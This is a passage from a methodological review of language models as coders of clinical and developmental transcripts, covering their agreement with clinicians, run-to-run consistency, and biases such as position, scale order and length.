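The models and the clinicians sometimes coded a remark the same way. When Annie laughed and said "I think if I lay down I'll never get up again", both ChatGPT and one of the clinicians coded it as humour. Agreement between models and clinicians was much lower over whole sessions. The table gives the absolute-agreement ICC between raters' counts of the twelve defences. Where a model is compared with both clinicians, there is a separate figure for each.

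| Raters | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The two clinicians | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| ChatGPT and each clinician | 0.02, 0.32 | 0.47, 0.58 |
| Gemini and each clinician | 0.11, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.48 |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Each ICC is calculated from only twelve pairs of counts, so the uncertainty is large. The intervals for the clinicians (0.28 to 0.91) and the two models (−0.18 to 0.78) overlap heavily in the first session, but they do not overlap in the second. The ICCs also compare totals, so two raters who each found six instances of humour would count as agreeing perfectly on humour even if they had marked different passages.

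Antichi and colleagues conclude that the models found more defences than the clinicians and rated Annie as less mature, but this describes Gemini better than ChatGPT. In the first session, Gemini found 20 defences, ChatGPT found 14, and the clinicians found 15 and 12. In the second, Gemini found 34, ChatGPT found 20, and the clinicians found 30 and 25. ChatGPT's average maturity score for the second session was slightly higher than either clinician's.

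The researchers suggest that the models responded more to literal cues, while the clinicians considered what a remark meant in context. The counts for repression fit this idea. No clinician marked it more than once in a session, but ChatGPT marked it five times in each, perhaps because remarks about not remembering or not knowing are easy to spot. The counts for humour fit less well. The transcript records laughter, an obvious cue, but Gemini marked humour only twice in the second session, where the clinicians marked it eight and seven times.

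Broader categories might be easier to agree on. *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025) has annotators label a defence's maturity level instead of the specific mechanism, because identifying a mechanism takes evidence from many situations, which a short conversation does not provide. Annotators using this scheme reached substantial agreement on 2,336 remarks, according to *Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026* (2026), which describes a competition to automate the coding. But broader categories would not have helped much with Annie's first session, because both clinicians classed two thirds of the defences they found as mature, compared with 36% for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini.

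### Attachment

Attachment style is a person's usual way of seeking or avoiding closeness, especially under stress. The Patient Attachment Coding System infers it from how patients talk to their therapists. A trained coder gives each of the patient's sentences one of 59 markers, such as disclosing a recent hurt. The coder combines the markers into five scales and uses them to classify the patient as secure, avoidant or preoccupied. Coding a session takes about 90 minutes, and the study that validated the system reported very high agreement between coders.

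Bredgaard, Trinhammer and Bassignana (2025), in *The Language of Attachment*, tried to predict the class without the markers. They took 78 sessions, each with a different patient, divided the patients' speech into passages and labelled each passage with its session's class. They then trained versions of RoBERTa, an older language model used to classify text. On passages from 12 new patients, five versions of the large RoBERTa model were right 60% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 67% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, which had no such training, was right 29% of the time in a preliminary test, below the 33% expected from guessing at random among three classes.

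The 60% accuracy probably reflects no skill either. Two of the five versions were right about 61% of the time, but their recall averaged over the three classes was only 35%, compared with 33% for a rater who always gave the same answer. Those figures are possible only if one class made up about 60% of the test passages, so a rater who always named that class would have been right about as often as the average version.

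Bredgaard and colleagues also report that longer passages helped. RoBERTa-large's accuracy in development rose from 49% on single turns of speech to 56% on passages of at least 150 words. But the share of the most common class also rose, from about 37% to 48%, so the model's lead over always choosing that class shrank from about 12 percentage points to about 8.

These results provide little evidence about whether a model could apply the coding system. Human coders decide on the class only after marking every sentence, whereas RoBERTa had to learn the class from passages that might contain no sign of it. A fairer test would have a model assign the 59 markers and use ordinary code for the rest.

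### Judgements about a whole interview

*Large Language Models for Psychiatric Interview Analysis* (Lodrant, Melinščak and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o could rate identity diffusion, the lack of a stable and coherent sense of oneself and other people. Clinicians had interviewed 25 adolescents and rated them from 0 to 2 on 15 items. GPT-4o received the official scoring guidelines word for word. Its total scores correlated with the clinicians' at 0.90, but its ratings matched theirs exactly on only 66% of items.

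The researchers chose the 25 to cover the full range from healthy to severely affected, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. GPT-4o may also have needed little of the theory. When it rated only how positive or negative each answer was, the average correlated with the clinicians' scores at −0.82. Adolescents with more severe problems spoke more negatively, so a rater could rank them fairly well by tone alone. Lodrant and colleagues do not compare two clinicians on these interviews, so there is no human figure to compare with the 66%.

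A harder test for language models is the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, in which an examiner leads a child through a series of activities and then scores the child's behaviour over the whole session. In *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose eight items that depend mainly on speech, each scored 0, 1 or 2. The open model Qwen3.8-27B rated 40 children, either from the full transcript or from a short list of quotations and observations it had first extracted. The table gives quadratic-weighted kappa with the clinicians' scores.

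| Item | Full transcript | Extracted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted interests | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Rapport | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Reciprocal communication | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Reporting events | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Conversation | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Stereotyped language | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Social overtures | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Social response | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Agreement was poor overall. From the full transcript, Qwen matched the clinician's exact score 45% of the time, whereas giving every child the most common score on each item would match about 53% in the full group of 48. This was partly because the clinicians had watched the child, while Qwen had only an automatic transcript that did not show who was speaking. It did worst on social overtures and social response, which people express partly through looks and gestures.

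Lin and colleagues also tested whether examples help. Giving Qwen examples from three other children, with the clinicians' scores, produced a mean kappa of 0.25. When they replaced all the example scores with wrong ones, about a third of Qwen's ratings changed, but kappa fell only to 0.23. The examples influenced the ratings, but Qwen did not learn the clinicians' standard from them. Studies that attribute better agreement to examples, including work on the Experiencing Scale, would need a similar control to show that the correct scores caused the improvement.

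### Explicit and inferred criteria

The studies use different statistics and samples, so their figures can't be ranked exactly, but the broad pattern supports the explanation. Agreement was highest for emotion words and for short answers with a list of correct replies, and much lower for defences and most of the autism items.

The results for single items give no sign that local evidence is easier to code. Qwen agreed with clinicians far better on rapport, which is an impression of the whole session, than on stereotyped language, where a coder can point to specific odd phrases. If long transcripts were the main difficulty, extracting the evidence first should have helped, but agreement fell on six of the eight items and rose only on conversation and social response. With 40 children, the figures for single items are uncertain, and only a quarter of the full group had any stereotyped language.

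*Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a study of counselling, is a clearer exception. Three coders with two years of counselling training rated single replies by counsellors, including how well each reply kept to the goal of the conversation. All the evidence was in one short text, but the coders' average weighted kappa for keeping to the goal was only 0.13, partly because one of them consistently disagreed with the other two. Two automatic judges had a kappa of 0.73 with each other on the same quality.

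Local evidence and explicit criteria are therefore separate advantages, and explicit criteria seem to matter more. Even a single sentence can be very hard to code if the scheme doesn't specify which of its features count. The marking scheme for the mind-reading test specifies this in detail. Training did something similar for emotional investment by showing the models how experts apply the rules.

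The evidence in a sentence completion is contained in a short text, but it often isn't explicit, because the same words can express reasoning at different stages. This may be part of why Madl and Cook-Greuter's scorer did much better with its narrow rubrics than when they asked it directly for the stage. Kegan's interview is harder to score because the evidence is spread over an hour of talk and interviewees rarely state the structure of their reasoning outright.

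### When the human labels may be wrong

All these comparisons treat the human label as correct, and the defence study shows how much can depend on that assumption. The clinicians in each pair coded separately, then met with a supervisor and agreed on a final list. The two lists contained 58 defences in total. The researchers merged the two models' codes in the same way, but without discussion, and got 80 defences. Only 31 appeared on both the clinicians' and the models' lists.

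The clinicians and their supervisor then reviewed the 49 defences that only the models had named, accepting 21 and rejecting 28. The models' codes were 39% correct when judged against the clinicians' original lists, and 65% correct when the accepted defences were added. The original lists had missed 21 of 79 defences (27%).

The clinicians made these omissions despite agreeing closely with each other. In the second session their ICC was 0.95, yet they accepted 14 of the models' 28 additional codes. They shared a theoretical background and had practised coding under the same supervisor, so they may have tended to overlook the same things. When both clinicians miss a defence, they still count as agreeing, and a model that correctly identifies it is marked wrong.

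The 21 accepted codes do not prove that the models were right, however. The clinicians knew which suggestions came from the models, and people may accept a plausible suggestion that they would never have made themselves. Nobody mixed in false suggestions to see how many the clinicians would accept. The clinicians also did not reconsider the 27 defences that they had named and both models had missed, so the review could add to the human lists but not remove anything from them.

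A better review would mix the clinicians' codes, the models' codes and some deliberately wrong ones, and ask other trained coders to judge them without knowing the source. Researchers could then report the model's agreement with both the original labels and the reviewed ones. For developmental coding, this would be particularly useful at the highest stages, where human coders have few examples to guide them, so their disagreement with the model is weaker evidence that the model is wrong.

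## Consistency across repeated runs

A model rater may give the same text different ratings when it is run again with the same prompt. Many studies run the model only once, so their agreement figures would change a little if the researchers repeated the ratings. Low self-consistency also limits agreement with people, because random variation in the model's ratings is unrelated to the ratings people give.

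### Why the same prompt gives different ratings

A language model calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. A program then raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature, rescales the results to add up to 1, and uses these new probabilities to draw one option at random. A lower temperature favours the most likely option more strongly.

Temperature matters most for borderline texts. Suppose a completion has a 60% chance of E5 and a 40% chance of E6. The model returns E6 in 40% of runs at temperature 1 and 31% at 0.5, while at zero it always returns E5. If the chances are 95% and 5%, the less likely level comes up in 5% of runs at temperature 1 and only 0.3% at 0.5.

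On shared servers, a model's output often varies even at temperature zero. Computers round sums, so the order of the additions can change the total. A computer that kept only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and get 100, then add another 0.4 and still get 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and the total would round to 101. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the order of the additions depends on the batch size. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changes in batch size are the main reason outputs vary at temperature zero. So the rating of a completion can depend on how busy the server was.

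These numerical differences are tiny. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change the model's choice only when the two most likely options are nearly tied. But if the model writes a reason before its label, a near-tie can occur at many points, and one different word can change everything after it, including the label.

Naher, Langfus and colleagues, in *Assessing Mental Health Counseling Interventions with LLMs*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 whether trainers had covered a set script when preparing school staff to run parent groups. In one run, Gemini answered no for a section of the script because the trainers had left parts of it until later or covered them in less detail. In another, it answered yes because they had covered most of the key points. Answers varied slightly even at temperature zero. Over three runs per question, kappa was 0.85 for Gemini and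 0.79 for GPT-4o.

Some services let the researcher set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed doesn't keep the batches the same. Some software makes the calculation independent of batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that such software produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small Qwen model, but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. A later version cut the loss to about 34%. Researchers who run an open model on their own computer can often avoid the problem by keeping the batches the same. They also need to keep the number and type of processors and the numerical precision the same, because these can change the output too, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

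### How to run the check

A repeat-run check measures how much the ratings vary when the researcher changes nothing:

1. Choose texts that resemble the ones the study will code, with the same share of borderline cases.
2. Fix the prompt, the exact model version, the temperature and every other setting, and record them.
3. Send each text in a new session, so that the model cannot see its earlier rating.
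4. Turn off stored answers. Some programs save the answer to a request and return it when the same request comes again, which would make any model look perfectly consistent.
5. Rate the whole set at least three times, preferably at different times of day, because the load on the server varies.
6. Keep every answer, including invalid ones.

Ober, Zhang and colleagues, in *Using LLMs to Identify Indicators of Persistence from Students’ Dialogues*, found that GPT-4o at temperature 1 sometimes returned codes that weren't in the scheme, such as "Curiosity". They removed these before calculating agreement. Removing invalid answers can make a setting look more consistent than it is, so a study should also report how many there were.

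The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of runs that differ from the text's most common rating:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common rating / all runs)

Here are five invented completions, each rated five times:

| Completion | Ratings in five runs | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E4, E4, E4, E4, E4 | 0% |
| 2 | E5, E5, E5, E5, E5 | 0% |
| 3 | E5, E5, E6, E5, E6 | 40% |
| 4 | E6, E6, E6, E5, E6 | 20% |
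| 5 | E7, E7, E7, E7, E7 | 0% |

The average flip rate is 12%, which is lower than the chance that a second run will change a rating. For completion 3, for example, two runs picked at random give different ratings 60% of the time. Flip rates also depend slightly on the number of runs. If two ratings are equally likely, the expected flip rate is 44% over 50 runs and 38% over ten.

Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC) can also measure self-consistency if the researcher treats each run as a separate rater. In the example, alpha with squared distances is 0.91 and the ICC is 0.92. If the sample had contained only completions 2, 3 and 4, alpha would have been 0.35, even though their ratings would not have changed. As with agreement between coders, both statistics are low when the texts hardly differ.

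Rewording the prompt is a separate test of whether the ratings depend on incidental phrasing, and switching models tests whether they depend on the model used. Both tests also need several runs per text, because otherwise the researcher may mistake ordinary run-to-run variation for an effect of the new wording or model.

### Why published figures differ so much

Studies have reported alphas for self-consistency from 0.27 to 0.998. None of them used developmental levels, but they give a good idea of what makes ratings repeatable.

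*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports some of the lowest figures, from three open models run three times each at temperature 0.6. On one benchmark, the models read two chatbot conversations and chose the better one or called a tie. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times on only 61% of the pairs. Alphas were higher, at 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79, when the same models judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. Adding examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning did not improve these figures.

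Consistency also varied by criterion. When the models rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen were highly consistent on coherence and factual accuracy but very inconsistent on fluency. This may be because nearly all the summaries were fluent, rather than because fluency is harder to judge. Alpha would then be low because the summaries differed little, which is also why it was low for completions 2, 3 and 4.

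Close choices are especially unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models 29 questions, each with two answers of similar quality, and asked them 50 times which answer was better. At temperature 1, the average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The flips were concentrated in fifteen of the questions, which had an average flip rate of 23.6%, while the other fourteen averaged 2.9%. Yagubyan takes the overall average to mean that about one verdict in seven would change on a second run, but the true share is higher, as with completion 3.

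At temperature zero, the flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though GPT-4.1-mini still split evenly on one question. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the servers. The order of the two answers could also explain some of them if it was randomised between runs, as it was in the main experiment. A model sensitive to order could then change its verdict even if it always gave the same output for the same prompt.

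Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical scores, and consistency varies by model. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three models grade 15 Thai bar-exam answers from 0 to 10, three times each at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus was effectively deterministic, with an alpha of 0.998. Alpha was 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro, whose scores for the same answer had an average standard deviation of 0.39 points. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used only 15 answers.

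In other tasks, temperature has little effect on consistency. Ober and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini code more than 10,000 turns from 107 pupils' conversations with computer characters in a maths assessment. The codes included persistence and self-efficacy, the belief that one can succeed at a task. Each model coded every turn twice at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with about two months between runs. Kappa between the two runs was 0.87 to 0.89 for every combination of model and temperature, and GPT-4o-mini was slightly more consistent at 0.3 than at 0. Most turns were probably clear enough that random draws rarely changed the code. The disagreement at temperature 0 must have had another source, such as the batches or changes to the service between runs.

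The range of texts can affect measured consistency as much as the settings do. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used material closer to Loevinger's test, but the respondents were AI models rather than people. They completed stems such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100 of the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully in line with human values. Over three runs at temperature zero, the ICC was 0.98, and 94% of the completions got the same score every time. But Schreiber and Goldstein had deliberately chosen similar numbers of low-, middle- and high-scoring completions, and 39% of Claude's scores were 0 or 10. When texts differ this much, small changes between runs barely lower the ICC.

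Yagubyan's texts, at the other extreme, were nearly all good answers, and their scores averaged above 9 when the two models scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. The ICCs were 0.58 and 0.77, although an answer's score typically varied by only about 0.6 points between runs. A study should therefore report the run-to-run standard deviation in points or stages as well as the ICC.

### Changing the wording or the model

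In the studies that tested both, the same model agreed with itself much better than with another model:

| Study | Temperature | Same model, repeated | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 0 | alpha 0.88 to 1.00 | alpha 0.77 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 0 | ICC 0.98 | alpha 0.63 |
| Ober and colleagues, self-efficacy only | 0 to 1 | kappa 0.79 to 0.83 | kappa 0.46 |

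Schreiber and Goldstein compared Claude with GPT-4.1-mini and found that their scores differed by 2.3 points on average, while the standard deviation of Claude's repeated scores averaged 0.09 points. They did not repeat the runs with GPT-4.1-mini, but random variation is unlikely to explain much of such a large gap. The two models were applying different standards, and repeated runs of either model alone would not have revealed this. Ober and colleagues found a much smaller gap between models across all the codes together than for self-efficacy.

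Rewording the prompt can also affect the verdict. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and ran each prompt 20 times on each of ten questions with two models. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of question and model. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt can give different majorities on a very close question.

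A model can apply a code consistently and still misunderstand it. One code in Ober and colleagues' study was whether a turn showed that a pupil found the task challenging. The models' kappa between runs was at least 0.83 on this code, but their kappa with human coders was close to zero. The humans used the code only when someone explicitly mentioned difficulty, which almost never happened. GPT-4o applied it to about a quarter of the turns to which it assigned any code. Similarly, a model that always favours the first of two answers can give perfectly repeatable results.

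A rater can also be consistent because it makes few distinctions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 bar-exam answers either 3.5 or 7.5. A rater that uses only two widely separated scores will often give an answer the same score again, but it cannot distinguish a fairly good answer from a very good one.

### What averaging improves

Averaging several runs reduces the random variation. If the variation is independent from run to run, the reliability of an average of *k* runs is:

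reliability = true variance / (true variance + run variance / *k*)

True variance is the variance of the texts' correct stages, and run variance is the variance of repeated ratings of the same text. This formula leaves out bias, the model's steady tendency to rate too high or too low. The expected squared error includes it:

expected squared error = bias² + run variance / *k*

Suppose the correct stages have a standard deviation of 0.5, repeated ratings of one text have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the model rates every text half a stage too high. The table gives the reliability and the typical error, which is the square root of the expected squared error. The last column gives the typical error without the bias.

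| Runs averaged | Reliability | Typical error, in stages | Typical error without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

Going from one run to ten raises the reliability from 0.74 to 0.97 but reduces the typical error only from 0.58 to 0.51 of a stage. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave an error of 0.50 because of the model's bias, which researchers can measure only by comparing its ratings with those of trained coders.

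Real models also make errors that differ from text to text but persist across runs. A model might always rate long answers too high and plain ones too low. Repeated runs can't separate these errors from real differences in stage, because both stay the same from run to run. A reliability coefficient calculated from repeated runs counts these errors as true variance, so it shows only how precisely the researcher has measured the model's average rating of each text.

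### Mean, median or majority vote

Suppose five runs rate an interview at 3, 3, 3/4, 4 and 4/5. If 3/4 counts as 3.5 and 4/5 as 4.5, the most common rating is 3, the median is 3.5 and the mean is 3.6.

Taking the most common rating across runs suits categories with no order. With stages, it discards information about how close the ratings are, because a run that returned 4 counts no more towards 3/4 than a run that returned 2. The median uses the order, and a single extreme rating barely changes it, so it suits a model that sometimes makes large errors. Bronlet proposed taking the median of ten runs for STAGES. The mean is usually more precise when the errors are small and symmetrical, but it often falls between two stages, and rounding it too early loses some of that precision.

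When repeated runs are used to calculate a person's overall level, the researcher should combine the ratings for each completion before applying the formula. Murray's formula tends to pick out ratings that are too high by chance, and combining the runs first reduces this upward error. Applying the formula to each run and then averaging the results would leave the error in place.

Voting makes the model's most common rating more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct. If the model returns E5 in 70% of runs and E6 in 30%, a majority vote gives E5 78% of the time with three runs and 92% with eleven. This helps if the correct level is E5, but if it is E6, the chance of a correct rating falls from 30% with one run to 8% with eleven.

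On the factual-consistency benchmark, the most frequent answer was correct often enough for voting to help. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured accuracy as the average of the percentages correct on consistent and inconsistent summaries. A vote over three runs raised it from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen. They also report that turning off random sampling lowered accuracy, but only by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is about the size of the ordinary variation between runs or smaller. It is safer to conclude that a single run without sampling is about as accurate as a single run with it, and less accurate than a vote.

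### How many runs to pay for

The first few extra runs reduce variance the most. Averaging three runs removes two thirds of the run variance, and another seven remove less than a quarter of the original amount. Yagubyan found a similar pattern with majority votes. A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 87% of the time. Raising that to 90% took about three runs, and 95% took eleven. The fifteen least stable questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%. These figures measure only how well a few runs reproduce the model's own majority verdict, because Yagubyan had no human verdicts on the same answers.

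The value of repeated runs also depends on the unit of rating. When a model rates each of a person's 36 sentence completions separately, most of the random variation already cancels out in the average. Repeating the runs can hardly improve that average, though it still helps with cutoffs and with formulas that use only the highest ratings. Repeats are more valuable when the model reads a whole interview and returns one stage, because there are no other ratings to average with it.

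Ten runs often give a more accurate rating when they are spread over several prompt wordings. Suppose a text's rating varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs of the same prompt, and changes in wording add variation with a standard deviation of 0.2. Ten runs with one wording leave a typical error of 0.22 from these two sources. Two runs with each of five wordings leave 0.13, because the wording effects partly cancel out. Using several models can reduce error in the same way, as long as the models do not share a bias.

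A reasonable plan is to score a pilot sample five to ten times, calculate the variance between runs, and choose the smallest number of runs that makes this variance too small to matter for the study. If three runs are enough, the money for further runs would be better spent on human ratings, which can reveal bias. The pilot results apply only to the model version used, since a new version may score differently.

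### Sending unstable texts to people

Disagreement between runs can also show which texts need a human coder. The researcher might run every text three times, accept the rating if all three runs agree, and send the other texts to a person. This will miss some unstable texts. If the model gives a text one rating 70% of the time and another rating 30% of the time, three runs will still agree 37% of the time, and five runs will agree 17% of the time.

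Reading the model's reasons for conflicting ratings can help improve the coding scheme. In the example from Naher and colleagues, the model treated "covering" the script as following it as prescribed in one run and as mentioning most of its points in the other. A clearer rule might settle many similar cases, whereas a majority vote would settle only that one.

A model can give a text nearly the same score on every run even when the text is hard to code, as the bar-exam study illustrates. On three of the 15 answers, the student had reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules did not cover this case. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Claude's scores hardly varied between runs on any answer, so repeated runs would not have singled out these three as hard to grade. Using several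 models would not have helped much either, because Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored them between 5.5 and 7.

Human coders should therefore also rate a random sample of the stable texts. Suppose a study has 1,000 completions, and the runs disagree on 120 of them. The coders could rate all 120 and a random 80 of the other 880, without seeing the model's ratings. If the model is wrong on 12 of those 80, it is probably wrong on about 130 of the stable completions, which is more than the 120 unstable ones.

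## Known biases of model raters and their correction

A model rater is biased if something other than the quality being rated consistently pushes its ratings in one direction. Averaging repeated runs does not remove this error. Most research on bias studies models that choose the better of two chatbot answers, whereas a developmental coder rates one text at a time. Some biases found in those comparisons disappear when a model rates single texts, and others take a new form.

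### Position

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers test for it by showing each pair of answers in both orders and checking whether the verdict changes.

Norman and colleagues tested for position bias in their study of 21 models and about 541,000 judgements. They used MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human experts had compared in pairs. A judge without position bias that sees every pair in both orders should choose the first answer half the time. The models' distance from one half ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts.

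Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable model in the study, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. High test–retest reliability therefore does not rule out position bias.

A model rater can have a position bias near zero and still change many verdicts when the answers are swapped, because shifts towards the first answer cancel shifts towards the second. GPT-5.4-mini had a position bias of only 0.013, but swapping the answers changed 13.7% of its verdicts. Some of these changes were ordinary variation between runs, since its test–retest reliability was 0.889. A study should therefore report the share of verdicts that change as well as the position bias.

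Order effects can be much larger in older and smaller models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families and found that 55% of verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. Random variation alone cannot explain this rate, because if a model chooses one answer with probability *p* each time, regardless of order, two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%.

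The usual remedy for position bias is to have the model judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. This cancels the effect of position but also discards any real preference the model had on those pairs.

### Ties and the gap between agreement and kappa

The gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 percentage points. Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement, but the two figures do not seem to cover the same items. The raw figure excludes every pair that the experts called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include those pairs, with "tie" as a third label.

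A typical model in the study had a raw agreement of about 85% and a kappa of about 0.48, a gap of about 37 points. If chance agreement is one third, as Norman and colleagues assume, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.78. Under the same assumption, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement of only about 65%. Correcting for chance therefore explains 7 or 8 points of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from the ties. On RewardBench, a benchmark without ties, the gap averaged about 10 points.

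### The order of levels, criteria and texts

The order in which scores are listed can affect which one a model chooses, even when it rates a single text. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models rate texts on a five-point scale, rotating the descriptions of the scores so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A model unaffected by order would choose the score in each position 20% of the time. The table gives the results for four of the models on summaries of news articles.

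| Model | Chose the first option | Chose the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the order effect depends on the model, so no single order is safe for all of them. Telling the models to ignore the order reduced the effect by only about 1%. Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

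Averaging ratings from several random orders also helps. Ten orders raised the correlation with human ratings by at most 0.08, and the improvement was clearest for the models with the strongest bias. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the ten-order improvement, and five gave about 85%. Repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8% of it.

Five of the six models were least affected by the order of the options when the scale had three or five, and more affected when it had two or nine. Loevinger's scheme has eight levels, so it is worth testing for order effects by listing the levels from E2 to E9, from E9 to E2 and in a few random orders, then comparing the average ratings. If the averages differ more between orders than between repeated runs with one order, the study should use several orders.

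When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. In Xu and colleagues' tests, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 points in the worst case. Scoring each criterion in a separate call removes this effect.

Texts rated in the same call could influence each other in a similar way. For example, a plain answer might look weaker after an eloquent one. In the Muse benchmark, agreement hardly depended on how many texts shared a call, which is reassuring but does not test the effect of their order. A researcher can test that effect by shuffling the texts into new batches and rating them again.

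### The direction of the numbers

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to the numbers on a scale as well as to the descriptions. They reversed the numbering, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", and then converted the scores back to the original scale. If a model followed only the descriptions, its converted scores would match its original ones.

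Some ratings change on any second run, so Kim and colleagues subtracted the agreement after reversal from the agreement between two ordinary runs. This correction can change how models compare. On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 each gave the same rating after reversal about 81% or 82% of the time. But between two ordinary runs, Gemma repeated its rating on 98% of the summaries and GPT-5.4 on only 86%. Reversal therefore lowered agreement by 17 percentage points for Gemma and only 4 for GPT-5.4. The drop for GPT-4o-mini was 25 points.

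Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, though in several cases the drop was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the ratings from both directions. Averaging brought the ratings closer to human ones in 13 of 14 comparisons, but raised the rank correlation by at most 0.04. Some of this gain might also have come from averaging two runs in the same direction, because the average of two ratings contains less random error than a single rating.

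Reversing the numbers of Kegan's stages can give ambiguous results, because models have learned from published texts that stage 5 is the highest. A model that rated people differently when "stage 1" meant the self-transforming mind might be relying on the number's usual meaning. Letters would work better, with A as the lowest level in half of the runs and the highest in the other half. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes related tests that change the symbols used for scores or the score attached to a reference answer.

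### Length

Length bias is a tendency to rate longer texts higher than their content deserves. Norman and colleagues say it accounted for 20% to 40% of the variance in studies from 2023, but in their own data, the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 models.

Values this close to zero for every model may mean that the measure is insensitive. Fuller answers are often better, so even a fair judge's verdicts would usually correlate somewhat with length. Norman and colleagues also warn against applying the result beyond the one comparison prompt they used.

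Studies of single texts show why a correlation between length and score is hard to interpret. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model judges scored exam-style answers written by two other models. Among answers to the same question, length and score had a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. Yet the two models' average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868, even though one wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's. The study concludes that judges rewarded answers for covering more of the criteria, which takes more words. This is plausible, but a bias toward length could also have hidden a real difference in quality between the two models.

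Changing the length without changing the content is a better test. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) duplicated text within responses, which generally lowered the scores from a system based on a language model, although duplication had raised scores in studies of older systems. For a sentence completion, a researcher could pad "I work out what I can't give up and bend on the rest" to "Well, what I generally tend to do in that sort of situation is work out what I can't give up and then bend on the rest." The two versions should get the same level.

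Some studies adjust the scores statistically instead. They estimate how much the score rises with length and subtract that amount:

adjusted score = score − slope × (log of length − log of reference length)

In *NoeVera* (2026), a study of AI research systems, an adjustment of this kind moved scores by less than 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale and changed no ranking. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated its slope from answers to the same medical cases, written under prompts that asked for different degrees of detail. This prevents differences between cases and writers from affecting the slope, but a more detailed answer may still deserve a higher score.

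In developmental coding, correcting for length could do more harm than the length bias itself. Weighing two people's conflicting needs usually takes more words than stating a rule, so some of the relationship between length and developmental level is real. Subtracting it would lower the ratings of people who wrote more because their reasoning was more complex.

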